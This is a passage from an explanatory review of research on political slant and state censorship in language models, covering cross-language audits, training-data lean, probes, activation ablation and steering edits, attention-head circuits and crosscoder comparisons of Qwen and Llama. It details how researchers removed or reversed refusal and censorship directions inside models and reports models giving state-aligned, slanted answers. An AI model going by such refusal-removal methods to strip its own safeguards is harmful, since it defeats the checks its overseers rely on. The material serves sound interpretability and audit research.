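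The fifth study found the same gap using real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from WildChat and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Users are more likely to encounter this gap in practical tasks than in direct questions about politics. About half of the conversations on Chinese politics that the researchers sampled from WildChat were requests to generate text, often for school essays or work.

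None of these comparisons has a neutral reference point. If the Chinese answer is more favourable, the English one may be balanced, or it may reflect hostile English-language coverage. A gap between the two answers shows that at least one of them isn't neutral, but it doesn't show which is further from the truth.

### Press freedom and language in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries other than China. Each is home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supply much of the training text about its politics in that language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. For the countries with the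 freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

The results were similar when the researchers used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. The pattern did not appear when they asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, which rules out the explanation that some languages produce warmer answers about everything.

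But the study is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Their citizens may praise the government out of fear or conviction, without being told what to write. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance of three models' answers about the war in Ukraine also changed with the language of the question. The differences resembled those in public opinion, UN votes and aid to Ukraine. Either propaganda or ordinary text by people who disagree could produce this pattern. The researchers did not trace particular narratives through the training data, so they can't tell which did.

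Waight and colleagues also found language-specific answers about vaccination schedules, where the influential institutions are health authorities. The mechanism they propose would apply to any institution that publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language with few other sources. State media are especially powerful because the state can also remove competing text.

### What changed with newer models

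The researchers ran most of the Chinese–English audits between November 2023 and September 2024, and the study of 37 countries in early 2025. After *Nature* accepted the paper, they repeated three of the six studies on models that were new when the paper was published and posted the results on a companion website.

*Model Audit* put the 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time, six language models judged the answers, and the study excluded, for each model, any question it had refused in either language. That removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results for those two cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

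*Cross-National Audit* again found that answers in the national language were more favourable where the press was less free. Refusal rates varied even more widely here, from 2.5 percent of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*Memorization Evidence* found that newer and larger models completed more of the official phrases than older ones had. Part of this increase may come from the method, because longer outputs have more chances to contain a match. The researchers used a new rule for all the models, looking for the expected words anywhere in the output, but they had allowed the new models up to 256 tokens and the old ones only 64.

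The most useful addition separates the influence of language from that of the developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small language gap, with the Chinese answer about China winning only 59 percent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. For *Cross-Model Audit*, the researchers treated each combination of model and language as a player in a tournament and estimated its strength *s* from the pairwise results:

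*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

They report that V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. At those odds, it would give the more favourable answer about 98 percent of the time when compared with an average model. The original paper found a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, which gave the more favourable answer about China on 99 percent of questions when compared with GPT-4o in the same language.

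Models from both countries therefore show the language gap, but the American models don't share DeepSeek's strong preference for China in English. Shared web text could explain the gap, but it can't easily explain why DeepSeek differs so much from American models that were also trained on the web. DeepSeek's post-training is the obvious possible cause. A different pretraining corpus is another, since Chinese rules require developers to filter their text and the Llama experiment showed that Chinese state text can also affect answers in English.

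The researchers repeated three of the experiments on newer models, but not the one on Llama. The evidence that the pattern persists is therefore much more recent than the evidence for its cause.

Web search can also bring state media into an answer without any change to the model's weights. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that when models retrieved state media aimed at foreign audiences, their answers differed more between languages. A test of an assistant with search switched on may therefore detect a slant that isn't in the downloaded model.

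### Left and right in English-language training data

English training data also has a political slant. Ceron and colleagues, who found political positions already present in Olmo 3's base model, also examined the training data of Olmo 3 and two other models. They drew large random samples from six English-language datasets and had two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covers documents with no political content as well as those with no clear lean. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the positions in each dataset and those of the model trained on it.

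| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
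| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contains less political content, but that content is more one-sided. Language models that lean politically may be unreliable at identifying neutral text, so the researchers checked the results in two ways. On news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier identified 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that it underestimates the imbalance. A separate count, based on the known politics of the news outlets in three of the pretraining datasets, also showed a left lean.

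To get the correlations, Ceron and colleagues had another model judge whether each political document supported or opposed eight general policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. They scored each dataset on each policy:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

They then compared the eight scores with the model's positions on the same policies. The average correlation was 0.88, but each correlation is based on only eight points, and the four pretraining datasets are so similar that their scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model's positions would probably correlate almost as well with a dataset that its developer never used. The result fits the idea that models absorb the politics of their training text, but it can't show that a particular dataset gave a particular model its views,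 and Ceron and colleagues say it doesn't establish a cause.

RefinedWeb, which supplied the pretraining text for the Emirati model Falcon, leans the same way as the datasets behind the American models. Developers in different countries who train on the English-language web seem to start from much the same slant on ordinary left–right questions. The study included no Chinese developers or Chinese text.

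### How a near-neutral base and slanted text can both be real

These findings seem to conflict with those of Bladon and Bent, who traced preferences between countries to post-training and found Qwen's base model close to neutral. But Bladon and Bent tested forced choices in invented disputes, while Waight and colleagues judged the tone of free answers about real leaders and institutions, the subjects on which state text is most common. A model may well have learned to respond to a question in Chinese about the National People's Congress in official prose without learning to take China's side in a fishing dispute.

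The scores aren't comparable either. A win rate of 75 percent means only that one answer is usually more favourable to China than another, and both could still be critical. A base model could score zero on Bladon and Bent's test and still show a clear language gap in its free answers. Bladon and Bent's base models did shift towards China when prompted in Chinese, as Waight and colleagues would predict, though Qwen's base model shifted only slightly.

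All the models that Waight and colleagues judged, including the versions of Llama, had been through some post-training, so their results show that a slant from pretraining text can remain in the finished model. The results don't rule out a further effect from post-training, and Qwen's large shift between base and chat versions suggests that this effect is sometimes large. Asking both versions of Qwen the open questions about leaders and institutions, in both languages, would test the two explanations much more directly.

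The most plausible reading is that pretraining gives models from many developers a political slant that varies with the language, and that post-training can strengthen or weaken that slant, or add a preference that applies in every language. A model can therefore have a national slant that its developer never wanted. For example, an American company's model may describe the Chinese Communist Party more warmly in Chinese than in English, even if the company did no political tuning on China.

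This evidence partly supports the claim that models from different countries are the same underneath, since American and Chinese models show the same language gap. But what they share isn't neutral. If someone could remove everything a Chinese company added in post-training, the model would probably still give more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English, as its American competitors do.

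## Probes and edits inside individual models

When a model's weights are open, researchers can look inside it for the point where a question about 1989 leads to a refusal. In the broadest study of this kind, Frank, chief scientist of the company MACE AI, examined nine open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and Microsoft. The DeepSeek model is a small version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so the five laboratories' models are not fully independent.

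### Detection, routing and output

In Frank's scheme, a model detects a sensitive subject, routes it to a policy and then writes an answer that fits the policy. He calls the scheme descriptive because he infers the routing from the effects of his edits and hasn't observed it as a separate part of any model.

The scheme is useful because models can detect the same thing and still answer very differently. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. They found propaganda in 78 percent of the DeepSeek model's answers and rated none of them accurate, but rated most of GLM-4's accurate. Yet probes detected sensitive subjects about equally well in the two models.

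Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 come closest to a controlled comparison, since they share an architecture and differ in post-training. Each refused three or four of 16 Chinese prompts, but on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda), GLM-4's other answers averaged 1.08 and GLM-Z1's 3.75. This fits the idea that post-training determines how a model handles such prompts, but this is only one pair of models.

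### What a probe can and can't show

Frank's probes classified their training prompts perfectly, but this is uninformative because they did just as well on Qwen3-8B after he shuffled the labels. A straight line can separate three points in a plane however they are labeled, unless all three lie on one line. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for up to 4,097 points, and Frank used only 48 prompts.

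Accuracy on a topic left out of the probe's training is more informative. Frank's sensitive prompts covered Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Party, Hong Kong, and Covid. He trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each topic in turn. A probe that had only learned to recognise Tiananmen would fail on Tibet. Across eight models, average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8 and 100 percent. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. The activations for different sensitive topics must therefore have something in common.

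That common element may have little to do with censorship. The control prompts were unrelated to the Chinese Communist Party, so a probe could succeed by recognising Chinese politics in general. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99 percent, although nobody has suggested that Microsoft tuned it to meet Beijing's requirements. Models probably learn to distinguish Chinese politics from ordinary text.

Frank also picked the best layer after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates the scores. In a band of middle layers he had fixed in advance, the average score was 78.8 percent for GLM-4 and 83.3 percent for Phi-4-mini, though most other models' scores changed little. The Hong Kong and Covid tests used only two prompts each.

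### The ablation formula in numbers

A probe can show that information is present, but only an edit can show whether the model uses it. Frank edits activations with the formula given earlier:

*h*′ = *h* − α (*h* · *v*) *v*

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and that the political direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The component of *h* along *v* is:

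*h* · *v* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

At α = 1, the formula subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new component along *v* is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the edit removes the political component and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

For any strength, the component that remains is:

*h*′ · *v* = (1 − α) (*h* · *v*)

| Strength α | Edited activation *h*′ | Component along *v* |
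|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
| 8 | (−7.6, −11.8) | −14 |
| 20 | (−22, −31) | −38 |

Every strength above 1 reverses the component instead of removing it. In a real model, the political component is usually a much smaller part of the whole activation, so the edit disturbs the activation less than in this example, but it still changes the component by exactly these factors.

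### Why Qwen3-8B may have named the wrong events

In Qwen3-8B, Frank tried edit strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, all of which reversed the political component. In the 96 answers he pooled from across this range, the model often replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. He concludes that Qwen's political direction is entangled with its factual knowledge, so removing the direction damages the knowledge.

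The formula suggests another explanation. The direction *v* points from the average control prompt to the average sensitive prompt, so reversing the component pushes the activation towards the controls and, at high strengths, far past them. Since the controls were matching questions on other subjects, this could turn a question about Tiananmen into one about another historical event, even if the model's knowledge of 1989 were intact. An edit at α = 1 would help distinguish the two explanations, but Frank's sweep didn't include one.

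He did edit Qwen along a safety direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and found no wrong events in 48 answers. A strong push alone is therefore not enough to cause them. But reversing the safety direction pushes the model towards harmless requests in general, and there is no reason to expect that to make it switch to another event. This control therefore doesn't show whether the wrong events come from entanglement or overshooting.

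Frank also overstates the size of the effect. He writes that 72 percent of the answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date, but his table gives 39 percent for wrong events and 20 percent for wrong dates. The total reaches about 72 percent only if it includes the 14 percent of answers that were entirely off topic.

### What the edits changed in the other models

Frank reports that GLM-4, the DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini simply answer the question once he suppresses the political direction, but the figures show a weaker effect than he describes. Reviewers classified 32 answers from these models under each condition, and the table gives the number in each category.

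| Answers out of 32 | No edit | Political direction suppressed | Safety direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 (46.9%) | 17 (53.1%) | 14 (43.8%) |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the Party's favour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented or off topic | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Accurate answers rose by two, which could easily be chance. If partly factual answers are also counted, the political edit produced 24 acceptable answers and the safety edit produced 25, so the small improvement isn't specific to the political direction. None of the models named a wrong event, so the edit didn't damage their knowledge, but the table doesn't show that it released much suppressed knowledge.

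Most of these models refused few prompts before the edit. Out of 48 prompts, GLM-4 refused five, Phi-4-mini three and the DeepSeek model two. Frank reports that the political edit removed all refusals, while unrelated directions, such as one for formal language, changed little. However, the largest change from an unrelated direction raised Phi-4-mini's refusals from three to seven, though Frank describes this as a single prompt changing. In the DeepSeek model, an unrelated direction changed the refusal rate by 4.2 points, as much as the model's entire original rate.

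The edit's effect also depends on which prompts define the direction. When Frank derived the direction from prompts about Tiananmen, the edit reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject from about 100 percent to zero. When he derived it from prompts on eight subjects, the edit reduced refusals on a broader test only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent (he reports a 4-point fall, but it is closer to 5). If Qwen had one general mechanism for political censorship, the direction derived from the broader set of prompts should have captured it. The result fits better with several partly separate links between political subjects and refusal, with an especially strong one for Tiananmen.

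Some of the prompts Frank used to choose the edit's strength in Qwen3-8B also appeared in the test. He says a replication he ran with separate prompts resolves this problem. But the unedited model refused none of the two held-out prompts or the eight additional ones, so the edit had no refusals to remove. At two of the six layers, the edited model refused one prompt that the unedited model had answered.

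### Political and safety directions

Chinese developers could have built political censorship on top of ordinary safety tuning by teaching the model to treat a question about 1989 like a request for bomb-making instructions. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that the two kinds of refusal look alike in the model's responses. To compare them inside the model, Frank estimated a safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured its cosine with the political direction. The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

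In Qwen3-8B, the DeepSeek model, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine stayed between −0.14 and 0.06 at all depths. In GLM-4, it was 0.93 in the early layers and close to zero in the late ones. But with a broader set of political prompts, GLM-4's early-layer cosine fell to 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Zhipu may have reused safety training for a few subjects, or the first set of prompts may have happened to resemble the harmful ones.

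Frank's earlier estimates, based on only eight pairs of safety prompts, were badly wrong. They gave Yi a cosine of 0.83, while the larger set gave 0.06. He now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs, but he estimated the political direction from only 24.

One would also expect nearly perpendicular directions by default. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4,096, or ±0.016. Phi-4-mini shows the same separation as the Chinese models, so the separation isn't a sign of national tuning. The cosines do rule out a single shared direction for political censorship and safety refusals, at least for four models.

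Safety refusal and political censorship could still share later steps. Frank says that suppressing the safety direction in Qwen3-8B also removed political censorship, which would mean that they do. But by his classification, 35 percent of those answers were still refusals and 23 percent were evasive, so much of the censorship remained.

The stability of the political direction is a more promising difference between censored and uncensored models. Frank repeatedly resampled his prompts, recalculated the direction and compared it with the original. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 12 onwards, and the two Qwen3.5 models were similarly stable. The similarity was 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4-mini and 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4, which hardly slants its answers. Heavy political tuning may give a model a sharper signal for these subjects. That would change the representation itself,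 which would complicate Frank's view that post-training mainly changes the routing.

As described earlier, Qwen's political direction did not work in GLM-4. This result covers only one pair of models, but it shows that a direction from one model can't simply be reused in another, which makes it harder to edit many models at once.

American models can also link political content to refusal. Yadav and colleagues mathematically erased the distinction between political prompts and other provocative ones from a model's activations. The refusal rate for political prompts fell from 63 to 15 percent in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 21 to 9 percent in OLMo 7B. They didn't test any Chinese models this way. Their refusal rate also leaves out nonsensical answers, so it wouldn't show any damage the erasure did to the model.

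### From refusals to slanted answers

Most of these edits target refusals, but refusals are becoming a poor measure of censorship in Alibaba's models. Refusals of Frank's Chinese-language prompts rose and then fell to zero, while the average slant of the answers the models did give rose from 4.33 in Qwen2.5-7B to 4.83 in Qwen3-8B and 5.00, the top of the scale, in the two Qwen3.5 models. A test that counted only refusals would have rated the newest models the least censored, although their answers were the most slanted.

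The zero for the larger Qwen3.5 model depends on how a refusal is defined. Two of its 16 answers were short stock statements that the automated judge also marked as resembling refusals. The same judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, supplied the slant scores, and it labels too many answers as politically evasive. In a separate set of 96 answers, it marked 43 as evasive, and the human reviewer agreed on only 14. Frank hasn't checked the scores of 5.00 against human ratings.

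Studies of models that also process images provide independent support. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, ran 21,708 trials on nine such models, seven of them Chinese. They scored refusal separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the government's account. Over four Qwen generations, from Qwen2-VL-7B to Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose. Two automated judges scored every answer, and on a sample of 200 their labels agreed with the majority of three human experts 89.2 percent of the time. The models also grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the last has a different architecture, so a change in Alibaba's tuning is only one possible cause.

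Yang and colleagues also found that the slant depends on recognising the subject. They reduced 14 iconic photographs to outlines, blurs and silhouettes, and some politically famous images still produced state-aligned framing as silhouettes. The trigger must be more general than a particular word or pattern of pixels, which fits a detection stage.

Frank's screen of 46 models shows how unreliable small tests of censorship can be. He compared each model's censorship of Chinese subjects with its treatment of matching Western ones. A pilot with eight prompts of each kind suggested large differences in 14 models, but most of these disappeared with 32 of each kind. The gap fell from 88 points to 9 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and from 75 to −3 for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, but rose from −50 to +74 for Baidu's ERNIE.

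Of the 38 models with usable results in the larger screen, 29 had gaps within 10 points of zero, including several Chinese ones. Eight models, five of them Chinese, censored Chinese subjects noticeably more. The other three were Amazon's Nova, Writer's Palmyra and a model from the South Korean company Upstage. Frank's conclusion that this kind of censorship is concentrated in a few Chinese models is fair, but Nova's gap of 38 points was the third largest. Several of his editing results depend on samples no larger than this screen's, so they could change as much in a bigger test.

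### Attention heads in the middle layers

In a follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that carry out the routing. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads.

Frank paired each sensitive prompt *s* with a matched control *c* and had the model write a short answer to the control. He then measured how unlikely the model found that same answer after each prompt, as the average negative log-probability per token, ℓ. The gap between the two prompts is:

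*G* = ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*c*)

A large gap means that the sensitive prompt steers the model away from an ordinary answer. Next he swapped the activation of a single head between the two prompts:

necessity = [ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*s*, with the head's activation from *c*)] / *G*

sufficiency = [ℓ(*c*, with the head's activation from *s*) − ℓ(*c*)] / *G*

If the head matters, giving it the control's activation should narrow the gap, and giving it the sensitive prompt's activation should create one where there was none.

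In Qwen3-8B, the signal for a sensitive subject forms at layers 15 and 16. A head at layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, then attends to the sensitive word. Heads at layers 22 and 23, which he calls amplifiers, strengthen the push towards refusal. When he switched the gate off, five of six later heads contributed less. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B showed the same order, both with a gate at layer 13.

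The individual effects are small. Swapping Qwen's gate closed 1.13 percent of the gap on a sensitive prompt and opened 0.34 percent of it on a control. Both figures are well above chance, but Frank ran this test on only ten heads picked by earlier screens, so there could be a stronger gate among the other 1,142. Switching off the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for random heads at similar depths. In Phi-4-mini, which Frank tested on harmful requests, switching off the gate did not clearly change what the model wrote, and only an edit spread over several layers did.

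Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. Feed-forward blocks supplied about 23 percent of the direct push towards refusal on a varied set of prompts and about 61 percent on prompts about a single subject. Frank hasn't worked out what those blocks do.

In the follow-up, Qwen3-8B consistently refused to discuss only one of 15 political subjects, Tiananmen. It refused all eight Tiananmen prompts but only one of the other 112, so the "political censorship" circuit may mostly be a circuit for refusing to discuss Tiananmen. By adding or subtracting a political direction at the layer where the signal forms, Frank could reduce the Tiananmen refusals from 100 percent to zero, and stronger additions could make the model refuse other subjects too. Those subjects are evidently also linked to refusal, but they don't normally activate the link strongly enough.

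In an appendix, Frank notes that an edit with α other than 1 isn't an exact projection, and he calls his edits to single heads, made at α = 5, directional interventions instead. This correction to his terminology also applies to the edit strengths in his first study.

### Directions for suppressed answers and suppressed reasoning

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, used a formula that makes the difference between removing and reversing a component explicit:

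*h*′ = *h* − (component of *h* along *v*) + λ*v*\*

They measure the component from a neutral reference point. The vector *v*\* has the same direction as *v*, scaled to the largest component that a censored prompt normally produces. At λ = 0 the edit only removes the component. At λ = −1 it also adds a reversed component of normal size, and at λ = 1 it imposes the censorship at full strength. If a prompt already has the largest normal component, λ = −1 is equivalent to α = 2 in Frank's formula, and α = 8 is equivalent to λ = −7. Frank's stronger edits therefore probably put Qwen3-8B in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

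Cyberey and Evans derived two kinds of direction. One runs from complying to refusing. They built it from general harmful and harmless prompts, so it reveals little about politics. The other concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and is much more closely tied to Chinese censorship. They studied three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how often each model skipped its reasoning.

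| Model size | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Prompts sensitive in China | Refusals of sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion | 2.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| 32 billion | 1.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% | 43.6% |

The models skipped their reasoning in nearly all refusals of the 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, but rarely when they refused the 513 harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter model also skipped its reasoning without refusing in about 44 percent of its answers to sensitive prompts, and many of those answers gave something close to the government's view. Skipped reasoning is thus a sign of political censorship in slanted answers as well as refusals.

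These rates are hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, in which the distilled models censored fewer than 1 percent of the prompts. The two teams used different prompts and definitions of censorship. The input format may also matter, because DeepSeek advises users to start the reply in a way that forces the model to reason, and a model tested that way would hardly ever skip its reasoning.

Skipping can also be measured very cleanly, because immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning, the model writes either two line breaks, which end the reasoning at once, or one, after which it reasons normally. Cyberey and Evans subtracted the probability of one line break from the probability of two to get a score from −1 to +1, then used that score to find the corresponding direction in the 7-billion-parameter model. The component along that direction closely tracked the score on new prompts and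 was highest on average for the politically sensitive ones.

Removing the component (λ = 0) made the two continuations about equally likely. Reversing it (λ = −1) made the model reason, and it could then list reasons why the events at Tiananmen are a taboo subject, including political suppression and government censorship. The edit added no new information that could explain this answer, so the facts had remained in the model after DeepSeek's and Alibaba's training.

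A second example is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. When asked about Taiwan, the unedited model upheld the One China principle. At λ = −0.5 it described the question as complex, and at −1.5 it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. The answer changed with the strength of the edit, so the edit may have changed the model's position, and there is no reason to treat the last answer as what the model "really" held.

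### Where the censorship is located

Frank's edits worked best at layers 10 to 18, roughly the middle of the models he tested, and had less effect in later layers. A filter on the output would act after the model had worked out its answer, so if that were the mechanism, edits close to the last layer should be the most effective. Chen and colleagues showed that changing only the last layer can make a base model refuse, but these experiments suggest that developers' training doesn't work that way, at least for Tiananmen in Qwen3-8B. In that case, the model starts moving towards a refusal before it writes its first word.

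Developers don't appear to have rewritten the facts either. When asked in English, GLM-Z1 accurately answered the questions it refused in Chinese, and one of DeepSeek's distilled models explained the Tiananmen taboo after Cyberey and Evans restored its reasoning. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers are the main possible counterexample, but Frank's edits were strong enough that they could have caused the errors. Researchers have checked only a few famous events, so the models' knowledge of other subjects may still be missing or false.

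That leaves a learned link between recognising a subject and choosing a kind of answer, though it is less certain how narrowly this link can be located. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a study for the company Multiverse Computing, examined Qwen3-Next-80B, which is about ten times the size of Frank's models. It found the political refusal signal concentrated in deeper layers and spread over many dimensions, and controlling it took small edits at several layers. Its comparison was also better designed than Frank's in one respect, because it set sensitive questions about China against ordinary ones about China, so the direction it found can't simply represent the country. The political edit left the model's refusals of harmful requests in place, which supports Frank's finding that the two kinds of refusal are largely separate.

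The difference in depth may come from the model's size or from what each team measured. García-Ferrero and colleagues count a slanted answer as a refusal, and the slant might form in later layers than the decision to decline. Size probably matters too, because in all four pairs of smaller and larger models that Frank compared, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger one. A compact link in the middle layers therefore reasonably describes refusals in small models, but the link may be more spread out in the models that companies deploy.

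None of these experiments shows when the link formed. Frank attributes it to post-training, but the only base model in his study was a small Llama, which he didn't edit. If he had made the same swaps in the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, a gate in only the chat version would show that post-training had created the link. If both versions had a gate, post-training may only have strengthened a link Qwen had already learned in pretraining.

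## Comparisons of internal features between Chinese and American models

Separately trained models have different internal coordinates, so researchers need a way to translate between them to compare the internal features of a Chinese model and an American one. The most developed method comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

### One dictionary for two models

An activation usually mixes many concepts. Dictionary methods treat it as a sum of features, each a direction with a certain strength, and only a few features are active at a time. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one such dictionary for two models.

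Both models read the same text. The crosscoder combines their activations, *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ, into a single list of feature strengths *f*, and then tries to rebuild each activation from that list. Every feature *i* has one direction in model A and another in model B. Leaving out a constant, the rebuilt activations are:

*x̂*ᴬ = Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴬ

*x̂*ᴮ = Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴮ

Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. The directions *d*ᵢᴬ and *d*ᵢᴮ belong to the same feature because they are active on the same text, so they needn't resemble each other and the models can use different coordinates.

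Lindsey and colleagues first compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its own base model. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each version. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both versions, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or even opposed directions. This fits the view that post-training leaves most of a model's representations in place. However, the researchers call the work preliminary, and the method is biased towards that result.

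The bias towards shared features comes from training with a limit on how many features can be active at once. A feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces two errors, while a feature that helps with only one model reduces one error but counts the same towards the limit. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to match every word, and so translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation".

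Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. They divided the features into a set *A* for the first model, a set *B* for the second and a shared set *S*. The crosscoder may use only *A* and *S* to rebuild the first model's activation, and only *B* and *S* to rebuild the second's. Training minimises the sum of the two squared errors, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating:

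*L* = ‖*x*ᴬ − Σ₍*A*,*S*₎ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − Σ₍*B*,*S*₎ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴮ‖² + 0.03 *L*ₐᵤₓ

Each sum runs over the sets in its subscript. A feature in *A* has no direction in the second model, so training does not optimize it to be useful there.

With an ordinary crosscoder, researchers have to compare the lengths of each feature's two directions after training to find the features exclusive to one model. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had a direction in Qwen, typically about an eighth as long. Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the ordinary crosscoder and the version with reserved features on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one side. The version with reserved features recovered more of the exclusive concepts but generally produced more false positives.

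### The comparison of Llama and Qwen

For the main experiment, the researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of ordinary web text and chatbot conversations. The two models divide text into tokens differently. If "1989" was a single token in one model but split into "198" and "9" in the other, the researchers paired the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", where both models had processed the whole number.

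The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5 percent (about 6,550) reserved for each model and the rest shared. About 200 could be active at a time. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it most strongly, and flagged 251 of Qwen's reserved features and 351 of Llama's as possibly important. The researchers then tested promising ones by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction *d* to the activation while the model writes:

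*x*′ = *x* + α *s* *d*

Here *s* is the feature's highest strength in the training data, so α = 1 adds the feature at that strength and a negative α suppresses it.

One of Qwen's reserved features, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, affects how the model answers questions about Chinese politics. The unedited model refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made the model produce propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989 with the feature weakened (α = −1.5), the model said that accounts of the date vary widely and then began to describe the political upheavals of the time.

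In Llama, the researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Strengthening it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, while weakening it had no clear effect. Claude rated answers to 30 prompts for each feature. Strengthening either feature raised its score, weakening the Party feature lowered its score, and the text stayed coherent. The same steering had almost no effect in the other model.

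On the scale for the Party feature, 1 is open discussion, 3 is a refusal and 5 is obvious propaganda, so a lower score can mean fewer refusals, less slant or both. But the Tiananmen example includes all three kinds of response, and it suggests that refusal and slant in Qwen depend partly on the same signal. If so, Alibaba could have shifted its models from refusing to slanting, as it seems to have done with the newer ones, without building a separate mechanism.

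The feature's name also implies an allegiance, whereas Claude described it only as covering terms related to human rights in China, dissent and the persecution of activists. Steering shows that the feature also influences what Qwen writes about that subject. When the researchers strengthened it on prompts about other countries, Qwen started writing about the Chinese Communist Party, so it isn't a general propaganda feature.

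### How often the features reappear

A crosscoder starts from random values, so two runs on the same models can produce different dictionaries. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five versions with some features reserved for each model. Three versions reserved 5 percent of the features for each model, one reserved 3 percent, and one reserved 1 percent. The table shows how often the main political features appeared.

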